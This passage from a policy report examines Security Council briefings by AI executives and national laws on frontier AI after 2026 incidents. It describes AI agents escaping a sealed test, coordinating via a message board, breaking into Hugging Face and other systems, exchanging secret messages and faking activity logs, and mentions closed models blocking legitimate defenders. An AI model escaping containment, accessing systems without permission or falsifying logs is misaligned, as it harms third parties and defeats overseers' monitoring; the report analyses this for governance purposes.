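Ascension came to the Council as a victim and Google as an investigator, and neither had much to lose from stricter rules against ransomware gangs or spyware vendors. A frontier developer can also be a victim, if someone steals its model, and may be the only organisation able to repair a faulty one. But because it builds the model and decides when to release it, a rule meant to reduce the danger would restrict the developer itself.

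Attribution is easier when a known company's own AI agents break into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026, because the company has an address and probably keeps logs. Nebenzia's point about anonymity, which is serious when a gang hides behind hijacked computers in several countries, is much weaker here. Anonymity would still be a problem if criminals used an open-weight model on their own machines.

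The territory norm would need rewriting to cover such an accident because it refers to internationally wrongful acts, and a private company's mistake is not normally the wrongful act of a state. The related norm on requests for help covers "malicious" activity, not accidents. Under a version for AI, a host state could be expected to act once another government tells it that a developer's system is causing serious harm abroad. The United States would find this hard to reject in principle, since Neuberger asked much the same of Russia, but it could still refuse to make the rule binding.

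Host states also have stronger reasons to protect frontier developers than ransomware gangs. Russia denies sheltering such gangs, and no government openly defends them, whereas the United States and China regard their AI companies as sources of wealth and national power. If the Council could not agree on a statement about hackers, it is even less likely to agree on orders restricting these companies.

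Spyware is the nearest comparison, because the vendors are often lawful companies whose products create the danger. NSO needs an export licence from Israel's defence ministry. But governments are the vendors' main customers, so the authorities that license spyware may also want to buy it. Frontier developers sell to governments too, but most of their users are ordinary people and businesses. A country could close a spyware vendor without the public noticing, whereas closing a frontier developer would disrupt a lot of work. The American blacklisting of NSO is therefore a better model for punishing a rogue supplier than for supervising a large AI company.

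Google's Huntley described other companies' dangerous products to the Council, and diplomats could reasonably treat that evidence on spyware as expert testimony. But Google also trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. To judge the safety of those models, diplomats would also need evidence from a source other than Google, and the cyber meetings gave the Council little practice in getting it.

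## What company briefings on AI have led to

Executives of AI companies have briefed the Security Council at three formal meetings on AI since July 2023. The Council adopted no text at any of them, and the companies took on no new legal duties. Supporters of these invitations hope that companies will share knowledge diplomats lack and make public promises that, though not legally binding, would be embarrassing to break. Sceptics expect companies to use the briefings to shape the rules that will apply to them.

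### What an invitation under rule 39 means

Rule 39 lets the Council invite anyone it considers competent to give it information or other help. In practice, the country holding the monthly presidency chooses most of the speakers. The president names them at the start of the meeting, and they may speak unless a member objects. An objection can lead to a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. The United States therefore could not on its own stop the Council from hearing OpenAI's chief executive, though it could veto an order affecting the company.

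A briefer has no vote and takes on no duty by speaking, and the Council cannot use rule 39 to compel anyone to attend. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot wrote that he had decided to "summon" (*convoquer*) the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but either of them could have declined without breaking any law. A committee of the US Congress, by contrast, can subpoena a witness, and knowingly lying to it is a crime. The UN has no penalty for misleading the Council, though an executive who did so would risk embarrassment because the UN publishes a word-for-word record.

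### Clark, LeCun and two professors

Britain, which held the Security Council presidency in July 2023, invited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to brief the Council. Clark mainly argued that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors", according to the Council's official record. He expected companies to keep leading it because they had the computers, data and money, and warned that this would give them immense political leverage.

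Clark's most practical point was that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing whether a frontier system was safe or open to misuse. Companies therefore knew more than governments, and governments struggled to write rules that would hold companies to account. Clark wanted governments to invest in evaluating AI systems, and warned that companies might otherwise capture their regulators. He didn't ask the Council for any particular decision.

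Yi suggested that the Council consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security. The closest equivalent, the informal expert group on technology, first met more than three years later.

The United States held the Security Council's presidency in December 2024 and invited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. At the first meeting, Clark had focused on misuse and on how unpredictable AI systems are. According to the record of the December meeting, LeCun expected machines to become more intelligent than people but remain under human control. He wanted governments to support free, open models trained on material from the world's many languages and cultures, and to keep regulation from getting in the way of open-source development. Li put more weight on public investment in research and on basing policy on evidence.

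LeCun's advice suited his employer, since Meta published the weights of its Llama models. He had argued for open research for many years, so the advice could also have been sincere. A diplomat who listened to both Clark and LeCun would have heard leading people in the industry disagree about how dangerous their products were. The Council had no way of its own to judge which of them was right.

In September 2025, South Korea invited Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yejin Choi, of Stanford, to brief the Council as experts. It invited no company. According to the UN's transcript, Bengio wanted governments to have substantial visibility into AI development and control over it, so that companies did not make the most important decisions in private. He also asked for better verification technology, because countries that distrust each other will want proof that the others are keeping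 an agreement.

Choi objected that the industry had put most of its effort into ever larger models, which only a handful of companies could afford to build. She asked for public data sets, shared computing power and research into smaller systems that learn from less data. Both academics had interests of their own. They asked for more research funding, and Bengio mentioned LawZero, the non-profit he had founded to build safer AI. But neither represented a company that sold frontier models.

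### Four speakers in September 2026

France brought the companies back because of the accidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Barrot also described versions of Anthropic's Claude that entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under invented identities. Both developers had already promised to secure their models better. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident.

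Unconfirmed reports said the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had also been invited. The Jerusalem Post's preview, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, named only Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Neither Chinese company briefed the Council, whether or not France had invited them. The fourth briefer was Bengio, by then co-chair of the General Assembly's scientific panel on AI.

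Bengio spoke first and was the companies' harshest critic. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he accused them of admitting that their products pose catastrophic risks while offering "no convincing technical solutions". He also rejected their explanation that competition leaves them no choice. Stanciuc reported him as saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but he answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' dangerous behaviour.

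Bengio's boldest request was for governments to license frontier AI as they license nuclear power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). Xinhua reports that he also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Without a common definition, one developer could report only the cases in which outsiders suffered damage while a competitor reported every time an AI escaped a test, which would make the more honest company look more dangerous.

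*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping humans in charge of them, so that countries could compare evidence and check each other's compliance. He also wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could warn each other about weaknesses and threats. He added that the standards should not protect established companies from newcomers.

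Altman also argued that no company should train a model unless it can make a strong case that the model will stay under human control. If a government made this a law and appointed someone to judge the case, the result would be very close to Bengio's licence. For a developer, the most important difference is that Altman seems to have left open who the judge should be.

Amodei, who spoke by video, wanted the Council to start with a small agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that his example was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems, so that states could check for themselves what frontier models can do, and for common standards on testing, misuse and loss of control. Standards on loss of control would presumably have to cover when one government notifies another. The United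 States and China agreed to set up a channel on that subject the same month.

The Council apparently heard a weaker proposal from Anthropic than Americans already had. In an essay in June, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and said the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. He may have asked the Council for less because Congress could pass such a law, whereas any of the five permanent members could veto a Council resolution.

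Delangue spoke last, as the head of the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. He asked for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosure, including a duty to share full agent traces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). A trace is a step-by-step log of what an agent did. Investigators could use the full log to see how an agent got out of its test and whether it tried to hide what it had done, without relying on the developer's summary.

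Traces can also contain customers' data, trade secrets and, in effect, instructions for repeating an attack, so a law would have to limit who received them. Developers would probably resist sharing traces more than filing incident reports, because a company chooses the words of its own report.

Delangue also asked for open tools. When his staff tried to use closed models against the intruders, the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work, so the team turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need models with fewer restrictions, but weaker evidence for publishing every model's weights, because a closed developer could also give verified defenders special access.

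The speakers came closest to agreement on incident reporting. Altman, Bengio and Delangue all asked for it, and Amodei's standards on loss of control would be hard to apply without it. None of the four appears to have asked for a Chapter VII resolution. Delangue's proposed duty to share traces and Bengio's proposed licences would both need national laws, whether or not the Council ordered them.

### What the meetings produced

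| Meeting | Company briefers | Text the Council adopted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic | None | The Secretary-General set up an advisory board on AI, which he had announced at the meeting |
| December 2024 | Meta | None | Nothing clearly linked to the briefing |
| September 2025 | None | None | A non-binding joint statement by four members in December |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face | None | An informal expert group and another debate in November |

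The advisory board has had the most lasting results of any entry in the table. In 2024 it recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the General Assembly created both in 2025. But Guterres was already convening the board when Clark spoke, so these results can't be credited to Clark's briefing.

Barrot called the 2026 meeting the first step in an international effort to regulate AI, which he said would take time but was "irreversible". Events since then only modestly support this view. The new expert group is informal, and the debate on 24 November ended without an order to any state. As of early December, the Council appears to have adopted nothing on frontier developers.

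Talks elsewhere have not gone much faster. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding limits for AI by the end of 2026. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) found no such agreement four months before that deadline. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not leading on AI, but that nobody had shut it out yet.

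### What diplomats learned

The case for hearing from companies starts with Clark's point that they know more than governments do. The briefings have done little to narrow that gap. Clark complained in 2023 that nobody had standards for testing frontier systems, and three years later the chief executive of Clark's company asked the Council for common testing standards. Governments have made more progress by hiring their own testers, as Britain did.

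Most of the facts about the summer's accidents were also public before anyone spoke. Hugging Face had published a timeline of the attack, OpenAI had published its own account, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude reached other organisations' systems during tests. Speakers at formal Council meetings mostly read prepared statements, so a minister who doubted a briefer's answer would have had little chance to follow up.

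The General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had also examined the break-in, and it released a brief two days before the meeting. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel found that loss of control requires a goal at odds with what people want, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits it, and that all three had occurred together in a real system.

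The panel's most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that the next one would be stopped. The Council probably got its most useful analysis from people with no product to sell, because a developer's chief executive has little reason to volunteer findings like these.

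Delangue gave the Council the most revealing information from a company when he said that similar incidents had happened inside frontier labs months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes free software. This supports Barrot's suspicion that governments hear about only some accidents. It also suggests that the Council should invite victims of AI accidents as well as developers, just as it invited a hospital executive to speak about ransomware.

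The executives' speeches help governments that want to regulate AI, because ministers can now quote the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to anyone who claims that the industry opposes safety rules. But the speeches did not change the American position.

### Promises on the record

Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each release was safe. Both men spoke in front of foreign ministers, and anyone can later hold them to what they said.

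The promises would be hard to enforce even through reputation, because neither included a test result that would trigger a delay or an outsider who would decide whether one was needed. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models within the previous week, after calling for the industry to "pace the frontier". The releases did not necessarily break the promises, because the companies may have judged the models safe, and the wording left that judgement to them.

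The Council may not have prompted these commitments. Amodei had already called for a slower pace on 12 September, and OpenAI published its proposal for standards the day before the meeting, perhaps with the Council in mind. In June, Altman had told G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

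### Whose rules?

The company briefers have tended to recommend policies that suit their employers. Anthropic keeps its models closed and spends heavily on testing them, and its executives asked for testing. Meta was publishing its models' weights when LeCun spoke, and he asked for open models. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing open models, and Delangue said the world needed more of them. Any of these policies might still be right, and people often join a company because they already agree with it. But a diplomat who heard only one of the three companies would have had a one-sided view of the options.

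OpenAI supports replacing American states' laws on frontier safety risks with a federal framework, according to its *Public policy agenda*, and wants the US government to play a leading part in setting international standards. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to the countries and companies that joined and followed its rules. Altman's speech to the Council was therefore compatible with two meanings of "common standards". They could be strict minimum rules for everyone, or a single set of US federal rules that would replace tougher ones in California.

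Strict rules can favour large companies too. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford teams of safety testers far more easily than a new competitor can, so a rule that costs them money might still protect their position. Altman's remark about not locking in established companies suggests that he knew of this objection. Amodei's call to let a regulator block models is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because the regulator could block Anthropic's next release. According to The Next Web, the industry has resisted independent verification more consistently than any other demand. A developer's willingness to accept it is therefore a better test of sincerity than its praise for standards.

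The Council has not yet written any rules on AI that companies could have shaped in their favor. The more immediate benefit to companies of briefing it is prestige. Amodei said in his speech that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing these risks. The company reported its four incidents that same summer. His audience included ministers whose governments buy AI and regulate his competitors. Google, another leading frontier developer, did not brief the Council at any of the four meetings, so it had no chance to reply there.

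The choice of companies also favours the United States, where Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face all have their headquarters, although Delangue and his Hugging Face co-founders are French. The only briefer from China was Yi, an academic. If the Council discussed a limit on publishing model weights, it would have heard nothing directly from the Chinese companies that would be most affected, and China could reasonably call the evidence one-sided.

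The country holding the Council presidency could reduce these problems without any new legal power. France made a good start by having a critic speak first. A future president could also invite developers from several countries, send them written questions in advance, and ask them to give the scientific panel their agents' logs before they speak. A company could refuse, but it would have to refuse publicly. The Council's panel on the Congo also had no power to compel anyone, yet three quarters of the parties it named answered.

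## Can the states that host frontier developers make them comply?

Although a company can decline an invitation from the Security Council, it cannot lawfully ignore an order from its host state. National law determines whether such an order exists. Several of the laws on frontier AI were new in 2026, and break-ins by AI agents that summer tested them early and fairly severely.

### The laws in December 2026

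| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | General-purpose models, with the heaviest duties above 10^25 training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California's SB 53** | Developers that train above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
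| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Much the same companies as in California | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| **US federal law** | No frontier developer as such | None specific to frontier models | None |
| **China's generative AI rules** | Public services that could influence opinion, whatever their computing power | Pass a security assessment and register before launch | Suspension of the service, and fines under cybersecurity and data laws |

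The EU has the toughest of these laws but hosts only one well-known frontier developer, Mistral. Its AI Act also covers the American companies because it applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the answers are poor, the Office can demand access to a model and test it, and the Commission can require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any frontier developer.

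The AI Act has a gap before release, when frontier developers do their riskiest work. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying (2026) argues in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, that this makes it doubtful whether the duties to test, secure and report apply to a model a company is still testing internally.

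California's law relies more on the companies. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer decides how to manage catastrophic risks, publishes its approach as a "frontier AI framework", and must then follow it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this method "trust but verify" (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, and officials then check the companies' claims.

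So far, host states have relied more on trust than on verification. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such models. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. No penalty appears to have followed. The dispute shows a weakness in the law's design, which lets a company write the rule, interpret it first, and loosen it in the next version.

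New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same three elements as California's: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Copying California has made compliance simpler for developers, but it has also spread the mistakes in California's law. All three states define a reportable incident in identical words (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026), so an accident that one definition omits isn't covered in any of them.

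### Washington's voluntary system

The federal government has placed the fewest duties on the leading developers, though it has the most power over them. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the voluntary reviews President Trump ordered that June give the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not know what the tests were or whether a model had passed them.

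On 29 September the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented them as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Leaving a voluntary accord breaks no law, though a company that does so might lose government contracts or goodwill.

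The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress has not agreed on a law that would override them. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft negotiated in September would also override state laws, but it would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December, so SB 53 still stands.

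An override would matter to the Council because it could leave the United States with weaker controls than it has today. If Congress cancelled state laws without replacing them, the country would have almost nothing to report under a duty modelled on resolution 1540. It would be much closer to meeting that duty if Congress replaced them with a licence or compulsory tests. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by CounselStack, California's emergency office may recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, so companies would not have to report twice.

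### China's registration system and draft export controls

Chinese developers need the government's cooperation to launch a chatbot. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a public service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of March 2025, the internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. The assessments include test questions, many about political content. Officials could delay a launch over a chatbot's answers about nerve agents, just as they can over its answers about Tiananmen Square, but the Asia Society found that no Chinese body yet had clear authority over frontier safety testing.

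China's 2023 rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. This leaves much the same gap as in the EU, and China's registration rules would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cases within hours. They were written for operators whose own networks are attacked, and it is less clear how they apply to a developer whose agents attack someone else's network.

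China is much more willing than the United States to punish its technology companies. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, Chinese regulators acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots. Most were small services rather than frontier models, and the campaign dealt with problems such as face-swapping tools and false information. The campaign shows that the agencies can act quickly against many products at once, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a dangerous model from a company Beijing considers a national champion.

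Of China's measures, the commerce ministry's draft of 16 October 2026 comes closest to controlling frontier models themselves. It would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A developer would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

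The ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, and the draft is much like the export clause in the illustrative resolution. But the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Since Chinese developers publish many of their best models, the exemption could cover much of what worries other governments. The draft also does nothing about a model that stays in China and causes harm through the internet. It is most useful as evidence that China accepts government licensing of model weight transfers, so China would find it hard to call such licensing unworkable if the Council proposed it.

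### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test that led to the July break-in measured how well OpenAI's agents could hack. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sealed environment with no internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left notes for one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

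Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. No government seems to have discovered anything independently, although OpenAI was headquartered in a state with a new law on this subject.

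That law did not apply, at least in the opinion of the officials who run it. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, but only if three conditions are all met:

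- the model used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
- the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena assessed these conditions in July. They were unsure about the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the second was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed a test of hacking and not of escape. They considered the third the hardest to meet, because the attack caused no injuries and little financial damage.

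The evidence for the first condition looks much stronger now. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had exchanged secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had testified more than two weeks earlier, so California ruled out a report before the best evidence of deception was public. A report might have provided that evidence. A better rule would require a short notice whenever a model leaves its test environment or enters someone else's system, and let officials decide afterwards how serious the incident was.

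California would have learned little even from a valid report. A developer has to give the date, describe the nature of the incident and indicate whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law (DWT, 2025), so the public might have learned less from a compulsory report than it did from OpenAI's blog. SB 53 has one tool for internal work. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. However, these summaries won't cover dangers the company has not foreseen.

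Europe got more from developers after the same event. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission, though the AI Act may not have required it (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that the next one might not be. Before the dispute was settled, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A developer that wants to sell in Europe has good reason to answer even if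 its lawyers think the law doesn't apply.

In the United States, most of the official response relied on laws that are not specific to AI. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*), though a senator's letter does not in itself compel an answer.

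These older powers are useful, and a subpoena can obtain documents that an SB 53 report would never include, but they fit this event badly. Consumer protection law covers misleading or unfair treatment of customers, and Hugging Face was a third party. Criminal hacking laws generally require that a person meant to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack another company. If prosecutors cannot show intent, they may be unable to charge anyone, even for a serious intrusion.

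The break-in was one of several such incidents. Meta and Anthropic both disclosed that their own agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after critics called the concerns behind it hypothetical.

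### An Australian database and an American company

The OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian health database is closer to the cases the Council would have to handle, because the agent came from a company in one country and the database belonged to the government of another. The statistics were less sensitive than patients' records would have been, but the agent still entered a government system without permission.

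No Australian law gave the government authority over OpenAI's testing practices. Australian privacy law requires the organisation that held the data, not whoever broke in, to notify people of a data breach. The country's criminal law forbids unauthorised access but raises the same problem of intent as American law. Australian investigators would probably have needed help from American authorities to get the agent's logs from San Francisco against OpenAI's wishes.

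California's law would not have filled the gap either. According to DWT's summary of SB 53, the state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list includes no foreign governments. The federal government could presumably pass on the reports it received, but no American law requires it to. The EU has a better mechanism. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries that have a confidentiality agreement with it.

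So the state with the strongest reason to compel the developer had to rely on another state that had little reason to do it. A Council duty to report incidents would be most valuable in cases like this, provided it required host states to warn other governments as well as collect reports.

### What the developers did on their own

OpenAI reacted to the summer's accidents faster than any legislature. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), according to Axios's August 2026 report on OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules. A few days later it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

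A longer-reaching pause came in September. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Altman was therefore speaking in the middle of a pause when he promised the Council that OpenAI would slow down when necessary. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company describes what it changed before restarting:

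- frontier training now runs without live internet access;
- its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them;
- a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt;
- staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

These are substantial measures, and a regulator could reasonably copy them. They also count against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, since OpenAI stopped for 11 days and released a new flagship model six weeks later. But OpenAI decided when the pause would begin, what it would cover and when it was safe to resume. No government had the authority to extend it, and the account of the new safeguards comes from OpenAI itself.

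Outsiders have had some access, but always on the developer's terms. For their August report, METR and Redwood Research examined 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Their findings about the agents are valuable, but they had promised not to examine whether the company was careless, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

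METR, which had a different kind of access to Anthropic, published a review in October 2026 of the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (roughly, through pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If that is correct, the risk could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's practices stay the same.

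METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have been too reassured, which is a strong argument for giving inspectors access to confidential material. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critic see the examples and publish a harsh verdict, but it could have refused, and another developer may do so.

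### What Washington and Beijing promised each other

The United States and China, the two most important host states, reached a modest understanding during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording from both sides. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, and said the countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same wording but wrote "AI" throughout. It expected the next exchange in November, while the White House expected it by November.

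Both governments promised to talk and to set up a channel, but neither promised to report any particular incident, to do so within a set time, or to restrain its developers. The announcements do not define an incident or mention companies. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, which seems fair because neither announcement is a treaty.

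The American proposal had been somewhat more specific. It was for a system to notify the other side of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it to Chinese officials on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Lim and Kok describe the main obstacles as rivalry, mistrust and American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology. An official who fears that a warning will reveal a model's abilities or weaknesses has a reason to delay or withhold it.

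In practice, a hotline between governments will depend on companies to report accidents. Suppose an American AI agent escapes during a test and enters a Chinese hospital network. The first person to understand what has happened will probably work for the developer, and no federal law clearly requires that person to tell the federal government. California could pass on a report from the developer, but the developer has 15 days to file one unless lives are in immediate danger. The hotline would be of little use if US officials first learned of the accident from a blog post. The Chinese government could more easily order a Chinese developer to report within hours, so the United States might receive better-informed warnings than it could send.

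### Where host states are strong and where they are weak

Host states see too little of what frontier developers do. They can detect the large data centres needed for frontier training, and the EU and California require some documents from developers. But they mostly cannot see how a model behaves before release, which is when the 2026 accidents happened. A duty to report escapes within a day or two would close much of that gap with little extra work, because developers already keep logs.

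China could order a developer to stop immediately, but an American president would have more difficulty. Under the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, the president can carry out Council sanctions by executive order, but that power mainly concerns dealings with foreign countries and their nationals, so it would be a poor basis for making a California company test its own models. American courts are also reluctant to enforce Council decisions directly. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), a federal appeals court refused to let private plaintiffs enforce a resolution on Namibia. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law before a Council duty on AI safety could bind OpenAI or Anthropic. The Senate draft shows that at least some senators are willing to consider such a law, for domestic reasons.

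Checking compliance is the weakest part of enforcement everywhere. The AI Office has the legal power to test a model but has only just begun asking questions. California's emergency office depends on what developers send it, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a legislative committee chair, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. METR's review suggests that even skilled evaluators with access to confidential evidence cannot yet be confident that a model is not dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for replacing faith in institutions with verifiable evidence. That would require better science as well as better law, and a Council resolution can order only the legal changes.

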